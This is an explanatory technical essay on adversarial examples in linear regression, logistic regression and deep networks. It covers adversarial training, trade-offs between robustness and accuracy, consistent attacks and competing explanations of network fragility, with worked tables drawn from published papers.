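More training data would remove errors due to chance, but the attacker could still shift the prediction. In *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) worked out the best weights for normally distributed inputs, an ℓ2 attacker and unlimited data. They measured errors against the true linear relationship, without noise in the true values.

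The table applies their formulas to independent inputs with variance 1 and true weights of length 1. A model that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1 in this setting.

| ε | Share of the true weights that the best model keeps | Squared error under attack, best model | Squared error under attack, true weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
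| 1.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.25 |

Below an ε of about 0.80, the true weights are already the best defence. Above about 1.25, the best defence is to ignore the inputs. Between these values, adversarial training helps, but at ε = 1 it lowers the error by only a tenth.

Adversarial training can help more when the inputs vary by different amounts in different directions. The best weights then have the form of a ridge solution. In a direction with variance v, the weight is multiplied by v/(v + λ), where λ depends on ε. With λ = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and one with variance 0.000002 keeps 0.02%. The gap between the two thermometers had about that little variance, and that model was fragile because it put a large weight on the gap.

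The formula also suggests a simpler procedure. Xing and colleagues first estimate the ordinary weights, using the lasso if most of them are probably zero, and then shrink them according to the formula. They proved that the shrunken weights approach the most robust weights as the dataset grows.

### Faster algorithms

A convex objective can still be slow to minimise. Gradient methods work poorly at points where a norm isn't differentiable, and general-purpose convex solvers become impractical with many inputs. On the full wheat data, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver hadn't finished after a day.

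One algorithm for adversarially training logistic regression replaces the term ε‖w‖* with a new variable that must be at least as large. The loss rises with this variable, so at the minimum the variable equals ε‖w‖* and the solution is unchanged. The loss is now smooth, and the norm's kinks appear only in the constraint. The algorithm takes a gradient step, moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, and repeats. For ℓ∞ attacks, finding that point takes little more than sorting the weights by absolute value.

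The new method has considerably better guarantees than gradient descent on examples perturbed by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With FGSM examples, getting 100 times closer to the minimum loss may take 10,000 times as many steps. The new method takes at most about 100 times as many, or 10 times as many with momentum, which reuses information from the previous step. For linear regression, the solver instead solves a series of weighted ridge regressions.

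### What happens during training

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, updates the weights after each example or small batch. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses this method for linear regression with many normally distributed inputs, an ℓ2 attacker and a new example at every step.

On average, each step is the same as a step of ridge regression with a changing learning rate and penalty. Both depend on q, the length of the weight vector divided by the root-mean-square error without an attack. With c = √(2/π), or about 0.80, adversarial training multiplies the learning rate by 1 + cεq, and the equivalent ridge penalty is

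(ε² + cε/q) / (1 + cεq)

For ε = 0.1, this gives the following values:

| q | Learning rate multiplied by | Equivalent ridge penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 8.98 | 0.0012 |

The penalty is strong when the errors are large compared with the weights, and it weakens as the fit improves, much as it does in logistic regression. If q converges, the weights converge to the ridge solution with the corresponding penalty.

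Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights keep getting closer to the best ones. In ordinary regression without noise, a small enough constant rate guarantees this, because the error on every example is zero at the best weights and the steps shrink to zero as the weights approach them. An attacker keeps the errors above zero even at the best weights, so individual examples still move the weights away from them.

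Noisy data cause the same difficulty in ordinary regression, where the usual remedy is to lower the learning rate during training. Sabelli derived the best learning-rate schedule for adversarial training, but using it requires knowing the best weights in advance, so it serves as a benchmark for practical schedules.

### How far a flat boundary can be from the data

Adversarial training can only choose a linear model's weights w and bias b. If a linear classifier labels two images as 3s, it also labels every blend of them as a 3, because the blend's score lies between theirs. A boundary that classifies every image correctly must therefore separate all the blends of one class from all the blends of the other. In the ℓ2 norm, the greatest possible distance from such a boundary to the nearest image is half the shortest distance between these two sets of blends.

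Suppose two positive examples are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a negative example is at (2, 1). The midpoint of the positive examples, (2, 0), is only 1 away from the negative example, so a straight boundary that separates the classes can't be more than 0.5 away from all three examples. A bent boundary could be about 1.12 away from each of them, because the negative example is 2.24 away from each positive one.

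Adversarial training can protect all three examples against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, but with a budget of 0.8 the attacker can flip at least one of them for any choice of w and b.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model can't stay constant around each training example and still give different outputs to different examples, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. So the only linear regression model whose output an attacker can't change is one that makes the same prediction for every input.

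## What does robustness cost a linear classifier?

Making a linear classifier robust can lower its accuracy on unchanged inputs or require more training data. Both effects are easiest to work out for data with a very simple distribution.

### Two bell-shaped classes

Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each input be x = yμ + noise. The vector μ contains the mean of each feature in the positive class, and the noise in each feature is independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The positive and negative examples therefore form identical round clouds, centred at μ and −μ respectively.

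For a linear classifier with weights w and no constant, the signed score y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w. The classifier is right when this score is positive, so

accuracy = Φ(w·μ / ‖w‖₂)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower every signed score by ε‖w‖₁, which gives

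robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂)

For these data, the true log-odds of the positive class at x are 2μ·x. This is the linear form that logistic regression assumes, so with unlimited data the model learns w = 2μ. These weights also give the highest possible accuracy, Φ(‖μ‖₂).

### Many weak features or one strong one

A linear classifier that gives a weight of 1 to each of 10,000 features with mean 0.05 has w·μ = 500, ‖w‖₂ = 100 and ‖w‖₁ = 10,000. Its accuracy is Φ(5), or about three mistakes in ten million. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can lower every signed score by 1,000. The robust accuracy is therefore Φ(−5), or about three correct answers in ten million.

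A single feature with mean 2, used alone, gives an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and a robust accuracy of Φ(1.9), or 97.1%.

A classifier with all 10,001 features available can combine the strong feature with the weak ones. In the table, the strong feature has a weight of 1, and the weight on each weak feature varies.

| Weight on each weak feature | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
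| 0 | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 91.8% |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 81.1% |
| 0.005 | 99.997% | 29.6% |
| 0.025 (most accurate) | over 99.9999% | 0.004% |

A unit of weight on a feature with mean m adds m to the average signed score but lets the attacker subtract ε. Putting weight on a feature with a mean below ε therefore lowers the average signed score under attack. The most robust weights are zero for those features and proportional to m − ε for the others.

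No other kind of classifier can do better here. The attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.05 so that its mean is zero in both classes, and shift the strong feature's mean from 2 to 1.9. The weak features then carry no information, and the best possible accuracy from the strong feature alone is 97.1%. Even someone who knew μ exactly would have to choose between classifiers like those in the table.

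Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a trade-off applies to every classifier on a similar dataset. Their dataset has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and matches the label with a fixed probability. It also has many weak features, which are normally distributed with a small mean, η for one class and −η for the other. The attacker can change each feature by up to 2η, just enough to give the weak features the other class's distribution. If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

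The 19% figure comes from the 5% of examples in which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so on the rest it must follow the weak features rather than the strong one. An attacker can take an example whose strong feature is right and replace its weak features with those of the other class. The result looks exactly like one of the 5% from that class, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all examples.

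Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a support vector machine trained normally on such data has over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one. Adversarial training instead finds the classifier that uses only the strong feature. They expect the proof to extend to logistic regression. On MNIST digits, their ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one did not use them. Ordinary training on just the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust model. Adding the weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

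The theorem shows that this conflict can occur, but not that it occurs in every dataset. Tsipras and colleagues built their dataset so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. The earlier images with an all-black or all-white half don't have this conflict, because every useful pixel differs between the classes by the full brightness range.

### How much more data robustness needs

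Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it can take more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two bell-shaped classes with n features, where each feature's mean is typically about 1 in size. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of up to a constant times n^(1/4).

An ordinary classifier can reach an error rate of at most 1% from a single training example, by using that example as the weight vector and reversing its sign if the label is negative. For robustness to an ℓ∞ budget ε between about n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√n is enough. With fewer than a constant times ε²√n/log n examples, any learned classifier, linear or not, has an expected error under attack of almost 50%, no better than ignoring the input.

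The accuracy formulas show why the extra examples are needed. Suppose the data has a million features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 15, and the attacker has a budget of 0.25. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, with the negative examples multiplied by −1.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | over 99.99% | about 0% |
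| 5 | over 99.99% | about 0.03% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | about 67% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, each weight is the true mean plus noise 15 times as large. Over a million features, the noise mostly cancels in w·μ, so the classifier is accurate. But the noise doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values, so an attacker can shift the classifier's score about 12 times as far as with the true weights. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise and removes this advantage.

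The proof that no method can avoid this uses one perturbation per class. Let z be the best guess for μ given the training data. If every entry of z is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data. The same perturbation works against every model trained on those data, which is one reason attacks transfer.

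#### Which costs go away

The million-feature problem and the one with 10,000 weak features differ in how the budget compares with the features' means. In the first, the means are 1 and the budget is 0.25, so the true weights are accurate and robust, and more data brings the learned weights closer to them. In the second, the means are 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. The true weights are the most accurate but have almost no robustness, and unlimited data would only bring the learned weights closer to them.

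Using a linear model can also limit robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also considered features that are always 1 or −1, each matching its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, slightly above one half. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. But a feature's mean is only 2τ, and no linear classifier can have a small error under attack once ε exceeds 3τ. Even when ε is at most 3τ, a linear classifier again needs many more examples for robustness.

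Rounding each feature to 1 or −1 before the linear step removes both problems. It undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is enough for robustness as well. The same rounding would undo most of the attack on black-and-white digits. Schmidt and colleagues found that it reduced the data a neural network needed to become robust on MNIST but made no noticeable difference on colour photographs.

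Some of the extra data doesn't need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes of prediction caused by the perturbation. Measuring the second kind doesn't require labels. They found that with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier can be almost as easy as learning an ordinary one. This makes sense for two bell-shaped classes, because the unlabelled points reveal the line through the two centres and a few labelled points show which centre belongs to which class.

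### The exact trade-off in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the best achievable combinations of ordinary error and error under attack. It assumes independent normal inputs with variance 1, normal noise in the true values and an ℓ2 attacker. Each of these combinations comes from shrinking all the true weights by the same factor. The table applies the paper's formulas to true weights of length 1, noise with variance 1 and an attack budget of 0.5.

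| Share of the true weights kept | Ordinary squared error | Squared error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first three rows are on the best curve. Shrinking the weights below 52% increases both the ordinary error and the error under attack. The first quarter of the shrinking raises the ordinary error by only 0.06 and lowers the error under attack by 0.23.

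This differs from the earlier result of Xing and colleagues, in which the true weights were the best defence against small budgets, because that result left out noise. Without noise, the true weights had no error for an attacker to increase. Here the noise leaves an error on almost every example, and the attacker increases it by an amount proportional to the length of the weights. Shrinking the weights a little therefore helps against any attack, however weak.

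The curve assumes unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues also calculated the errors of adversarially trained models for a fixed ratio of training examples to inputs. As the ratio rises, the models approach the curve but can't go beyond it.

When data are scarce, adversarial training can improve ordinary predictions. With fewer examples than inputs, a small or moderate training budget lowered the ordinary error because it restrained weights that would otherwise have fitted noise. With ten examples per input, adversarial training had almost no benefit, and larger budgets made ordinary predictions worse. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in neural networks.

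More training data can therefore widen the gap between an ordinary model's performance and a robust one's. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof of this by Chen and colleagues. We would expect this result if extra data brings each model closer to its own best weights and those weights differ.

The most robust weights also depend on how the inputs vary and correlate, which robust regression can only estimate from a finite sample. Xing and colleagues proved that this leaves some error even when the true values contain no noise. Ordinary regression can recover its weights exactly in that case, once there are as many examples as inputs. The minimum error for robust regression is much smaller if most of the true weights are zero and the method uses this. Unlabelled examples also help.

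### Does the changed input keep its label?

All these tradeoffs assume that the original label is still correct after the attack. That is debatable for the 10,000 weak features. A typical positive example has true log-odds of about 50, and lowering every feature by 0.1 subtracts 100, leaving −50. Someone who knew both distributions perfectly but saw only the changed input would be almost certain that it was negative, so a classifier that predicts negative is interpreting the altered features correctly.

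To exclude such cases, Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, call an adversarial example "strong" if it stays within the overall ℓ2 budget ε and moves no more than a smaller limit s along the signal direction, the line through the two class centres. The attacker can use the rest of the budget only in directions that carry no information about the class.

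They illustrated this with images of 19 by 19 pixels, or 361 features, in which only the central pixel differs between the classes. Its mean is 4 in one class and −4 in the other, and every pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The overall budget is 5.7, or 30% of the typical length of the noise, and the limit along the signal is 1.2. The table applies their formulas to classifiers with no constant term whose weight vectors are at different angles to the signal.

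| Angle to the signal | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, any change | Robust accuracy, strong examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 99.997% | 4.5% | 99.7% |
| 10° | 99.996% | 3.9% | 96.3% |
| 20° | 99.99% | 2.6% | 76.6% |
| 30° | 99.97% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

Under the usual definition of an adversarial example, none of the four classifiers is robust, and neither is any other linear classifier. If we count only strong adversarial examples, the first is nearly immune, but the other three are vulnerable because their boundaries are tilted in a way that barely affects accuracy.

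If the budget stays a fixed fraction of the noise, a linear classifier can resist changes of any kind only if the distance between the class centres grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of features. To resist strong adversarial examples, it needs only a constant distance, about the same as good accuracy requires. But its angle to the signal then has to be small compared with 1/√n, and ordinary training may not get that close. Support vector machines that Shi and Ding trained on 4,000 simulated samples remained vulnerable to strong adversarial examples at signal strengths where they were already accurate.

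Keeping only the ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero brought the machines close to the ideal. This worked because Shi and Ding knew that the signal was in a few pixels. The same step failed when they spread the signal evenly over all the pixels. Removing the avoidable fragility therefore required knowledge of the problem.

They concluded that ordinary adversarial examples are hard to avoid and shouldn't be a practical concern. To illustrate, they manually altered a handwritten 1 until people would no longer call it a 1. This change had about the same ℓ2 size as one that fooled a neural network but left the digit readable. A classifier robust to every change of that size would have to disagree with people about the manually altered image.

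That argument is good for digits, where the label is whatever people see, but much weaker for spam. Words common in legitimate mail are real evidence that a message is legitimate, so a spammer who adds them moves the message along the signal, but it is still spam. Under the strong definition, letting it through would not count against the filter. Whether it should count depends on whether the inputs determine the correct answer or are only clues to it.

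### Attacks that leave the true score alone

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) uses a stricter criterion. It assumes that a true linear rule with weights w* determines each label or its probability. An attack is "consistent" if it flips the model's prediction but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged. For an ℓ2 attacker, this is the same as setting Shi and Ding's limit s to zero.

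The attacker can then use only the part of the model's weights ŵ that is perpendicular to w*. If the angle between the two vectors is θ, a consistent ℓ2 attack can move the model's score by at most

ε × (length of ŵ) × sin θ

When θ is 30 degrees, a consistent attacker needs twice the budget of an unrestricted one. For other norms, a ratio of dual norms replaces sin θ, but a model whose weights point exactly in the true direction is always immune to the consistent attacker.

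This criterion reverses the ranking of the classifiers in the example with weak features and a strong one. The most accurate classifier loses nearly all its accuracy at ε = 0.1, but it has the true weights, so no consistent attack on it exists. Consistent attacks do exist against the classifier that uses only the strong feature. An attacker can lower the strong feature by 0.1 and raise the weak ones very slightly, which leaves the true log-odds unchanged and lowers the classifier's accuracy by the same 0.6 percentage points as before.

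A model that is nearly right can still be very fragile. Vilucchio and colleagues mostly consider normally distributed inputs whose typical length is 1, however many features there are. For a model whose weights are 8 degrees from the true ones and an attack budget of 0.1, their formula puts the chance that a consistent attack can flip a given prediction at 11% with 100 features and 84% with 10,000. This is partly due to the setting, where the inputs form a single cloud centred on the boundary, with no gap between the classes. As the number of features grows, a typical input gets closer to any boundary through the centre, including the true one.

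How much of this fragility is avoidable depends on how well training can recover the true direction. Some of the misalignment comes from the training method, and better tuning or a penalty on the dual norm of the weights can reduce it. The rest comes from limited data, because with a fixed number of examples per feature, even the best possible method usually leaves some angle between ŵ and w*. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore call consistent attacks "irreducible" under their assumptions, though this holds only for a given amount of data. The remaining angle shrinks as the number of examples per feature grows, and if the true weights are sparse or can take only certain values, a finite number per feature may be enough to recover them exactly. In Vilucchio and colleagues' calculations, errors from consistent attacks fell faster with more data than errors from unrestricted attacks did.

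They also examined models that receive noisy transformed features instead of the inputs that determine the label. Over the range they plotted, adding features to an adversarially trained model reduced its total error under consistent attack, which includes mistakes it would have made without an attack. But it slightly increased the share of correct predictions that an attacker could overturn. Both trends reverse with extremely many features, so whether extra features make such a model more robust depends on which error one measures.

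Consistent attacks must keep the true score the same, which excludes many changes that would preserve the label, such as a small move further into the correct class. The error under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error under all label-preserving attacks, and the usual error under attack is an upper bound.

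## Do deep networks fail for the same reason?

Deep networks fail only partly for the same reason. Near any input, a deep network behaves enough like a linear model that one step along its gradient often fools it. But this near-linearity doesn't explain why the decision boundary is so close to the input, and researchers still disagree about the reason.

### Networks built from nearly linear parts

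Each unit in a deep network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The most common function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit instead returns the largest of several weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers chose such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. For the same reason, designers carefully tune networks of logistic units to keep most units on the steep, almost straight part of the curve.

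As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the network's score is exactly a linear function of the input, and its gradient plays the part of the weight vector w. Over larger distances, or with other kinds of units, the linear formula is only an approximation:

loss at x + δ ≈ loss at x + g·δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The last term has the same form as w·δ, so the best ℓ∞ attack on this approximation is the fast gradient sign method. This method finds the worst change to the input only if the network stays close to linear over all changes within the budget, so its success rate is a rough test of the linear explanation.

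### What one step did in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda. They changed it with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness step in an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, then gave it a different label.

They also attacked a convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. With ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixel values, the network misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

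On MNIST, they attacked several kinds of model with the same budget of 0.25:

| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network is the least linear of the three. Its units respond strongly only near particular points, so its confidence drops when an input moves away from them. It still got more than half of the altered digits wrong, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that such networks don't generalise well. When they tried to train deeper networks with similar units, every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

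They then took a single image of a 4 and moved it further and further along the attack direction. The maxout network's ten scores followed nearly straight lines with occasional bends, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had imagined, the wrong answers would have appeared only at scattered points.

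Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they gave the softmax regression and the RBF network digits that had fooled the maxout network. Among the digits that each model also got wrong, the softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

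These results show that a linear approximation is good enough to attack a network, but not that linearity makes the network fragile. In a linear model, the smallest change that flips a label is |z|/‖w‖*, and the half-black, half-white images showed that this can be large. It can also be large in a network that is nearly linear around an input, so an explanation of the network's fragility also has to say why the score is small compared with the gradient.

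### Proofs for random weights

Networks with random weights are provably fragile. As noted earlier, a random linear boundary in n dimensions lies at an ℓ2 distance of only about ‖x‖₂/√n from any given input x. For an MNIST image, where n = 784, that is about 1/28 of the image's norm.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that random ReLU networks are about as fragile as linear models, up to logarithmic factors, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient in many tiny steps. The total distance is short, so few of the clearly active units switch off and the gradient never becomes small. Following it therefore eventually changes the sign of the score.

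Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough to find adversarial examples for random two-layer networks (*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, 2021). Their theorem covers smooth activation functions, and ReLU if the network has sufficiently more hidden units than inputs. The number of hidden units can be very large, but not exponential in the number of inputs.

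With 784 inputs and an input vector of length 28, a random ReLU network of this kind typically has a score of about 0.7 and a gradient of length 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length 1 would bring the score to zero. Such a step turns the input vector by about 2 degrees, which switches only about 1% of the hidden units on or off. The gradient therefore barely changes, and a slightly longer step flips the label.

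For random ReLU networks, they also found a direction that works for almost any input. It is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of that unit's output weight. It works because the ReLU function is the sum of a straight line, t/2, and a symmetric part, |t|/2. The units' straight-line parts add up to an ordinary linear model, and this direction is that model's weight vector. In the example above, the step along it must be about 1.4 times as long as the step along the gradient.

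Bubeck and colleagues described their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. Later work extended them to other networks:

- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the result for any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest.
- *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions, in networks with two or more layers.
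- Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, covered convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, which apply the same weights at every position. Their proof needs a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, though they expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

Depth can remove the effect. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so small perturbations barely change the output.

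An older line of theory doesn't depend on the network. For instance, if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any division into a few large classes leaves most inputs close to a boundary. Daniely and Schacham thought this missed the interesting case, because people recognise images without being fooled. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* adds that such arguments explain why adversarial examples are so common but not why a simple gradient step finds them.

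The theorems cover only random networks, which haven't learned anything. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. The closest test in this line of work is a small experiment by Daniely and Schacham, who trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. They rescaled the images to length 28 and found adversarial examples for most of 1,000 digits at a distance of a few units. This is somewhat further than the 1 unit typical of random weights, but still close. The experiment shows that the trained networks were fragile, but it doesn't establish that near-linearity was the cause.

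### Visible strokes and faint noise

Tanay and Griffin objected that linear models and deep networks don't fail in the same way. Fooling the linear classifier of 3s and 7s took visible, smooth strokes that resembled the difference between the two digits, whereas a faint pattern of fine noise with no apparent meaning fooled GoogLeNet. They thought it unsurprising that a simple model confuses digits that have been visibly altered to look more like each other, and thought this did little to explain why a much more sophisticated model fails on images that look unchanged.

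The contrast between the strokes and the noise is real, but part of it probably comes from the images, which differed along with the models. The attack could change each pixel by up to 64 brightness steps on the digits, but by only one on the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same large limit when they attacked the maxout network, which is also deep, on digits. In Szegedy and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, the least regularised linear model was about as easy to fool as the networks, and faint changes fooled Karpathy's weakly regularised linear classifiers of photographs.

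Tanay and Griffin's own experiments complicate their objection further. When they regularised a linear model badly, its boundary tilted towards the data and it too could be fooled by faint, noisy changes. They therefore divided linear models' adversarial examples by cause. Those that exist because a flat boundary can't represent the features people use look like meaningful strokes, while those caused by overfitting look like noise.

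Because GoogLeNet's adversarial examples look like noise, Tanay and Griffin guessed that deep networks overfit in a similar way, through a curved version of boundary tilting. On this view, better regularisation could in principle fix the problem, but they admitted that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible. The ℓ2 penalty that worked for linear models had to apply to weights on the pixels, but a deep network applies most of its weights to the outputs of earlier layers.

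Similar-looking noise is weak evidence for a shared cause, and some of the 2014 results are evidence against overfitting as the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout, pretraining and model averaging, three standard ways of reducing overfitting, didn't make networks much less vulnerable. They averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. An attack computed on the whole group gave it a 91.1% error rate, and an attack computed on only one member still gave the group an 87.9% error rate. If each network had its own accidental weaknesses, averaging the attacked network with the other eleven should have corrected its errors. The twelve shared their training data, so they could have overfitted to the same examples, but adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on separate data.

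### Real but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class even in new images, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting. A network trained for accuracy uses these "non-robust features", and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

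Their main experiment used adversarial examples as training data. Suppose a small change makes a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. The experimenters add the altered photograph to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people. They choose the target labels at random, so only the non-robust features in the new images predict their labels. A second network trained on these apparently mislabelled images still classifies unaltered photographs well. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them. In another experiment, ordinary training on images reduced to their robust features produced a network with some robustness to attack.

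This would mean that the failures of linear models and deep networks share a cause in the data. The earlier linear classifier with 10,000 weak features failed in this way, even though it had the most accurate weights possible and so wasn't overfitted. A shared cause would also explain why the softmax regression and the maxout network so often made the same mistake, because both could have learned the same fragile patterns. Near-linearity explains how an attacker can reverse all those patterns in one step.

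Critics accept the experiment but dispute how much it explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone, not just predict labels well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Both kinds could exist in the same network, in which case Ilyas and colleagues and their critics would each be right about some of the attacks.

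#### Newer explanations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Many tiny changes to features that should be irrelevant can then add up and interfere with one that matters. In small artificial networks, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that changing robustness changed superposition, so whether superposition causes the fragility there remains open. Logistic regression has no hidden units in which features could overlap, so if superposition is the primary cause in deep networks, linear models fail for a different reason.

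Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% probability. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so almost any picture of a cat is close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a truck. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions.

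Linear models fit this description too. In logistic regression, the inputs with a probability above 90% are all those with a score above 2.2, and they extend in every dimension. But the same is true of the classifier for half-black and half-white images, which isn't fragile, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The result for the 18 networks is also only a correlation, and some of it could arise because robust networks are less confident. They typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 90% picks out a more unusual set of inputs for them than for ordinary networks.

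### What hidden layers change

Whatever the cause, an attack on a deep network is a different problem from an attack on a linear model.

| | Linear or two-class logistic regression | Deep network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best attack direction | the same for every input, apart from its sign | depends on the input |
| Score along the attack direction | changes at a constant rate | changes at a rate that varies |
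| Guarantee against all attacks | exact, from one formula | a bound that is loose or costly to compute |
| Decision boundary | flat | can bend away from the data |

The first difference is only partial, because deep networks also have some weaknesses in common across inputs. Bubeck and colleagues mention earlier experiments that found "universal" perturbations for trained networks. Each of these fools a network on many different images and often fools other networks as well, although an attacker can usually do better by computing a new direction for each image.

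Goodfellow and colleagues considered the last row the most important. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant around every training example and changes only in between. No useful linear model can do that. But this shows only that a robust network exists. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training examples and doesn't reward staying constant around them.

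The final layer of a deep network is a linear classifier applied to the last hidden layer's outputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied adversarial perturbations to those outputs during training, the network had trouble fitting its data, much as a linear model would.

### Teaching a network to resist

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on equal parts of ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, recomputing the alterations as the network changed. Its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it still assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training also reduced a larger network's test error on unaltered digits from 1.14% to 0.78%.

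The maxout network's 17.9% error is lower than the 29% for the adversarially trained logistic regression, which only had to tell 3s from 7s. But the 29% is an exact worst case, while the 17.9% is the error under the fast gradient sign method, only one of many possible attacks. The maxout network's true worst-case error could be much higher.

According to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained this way are still fooled by attacks that take several smaller gradient steps, and that training against those stronger attacks gives better protection.

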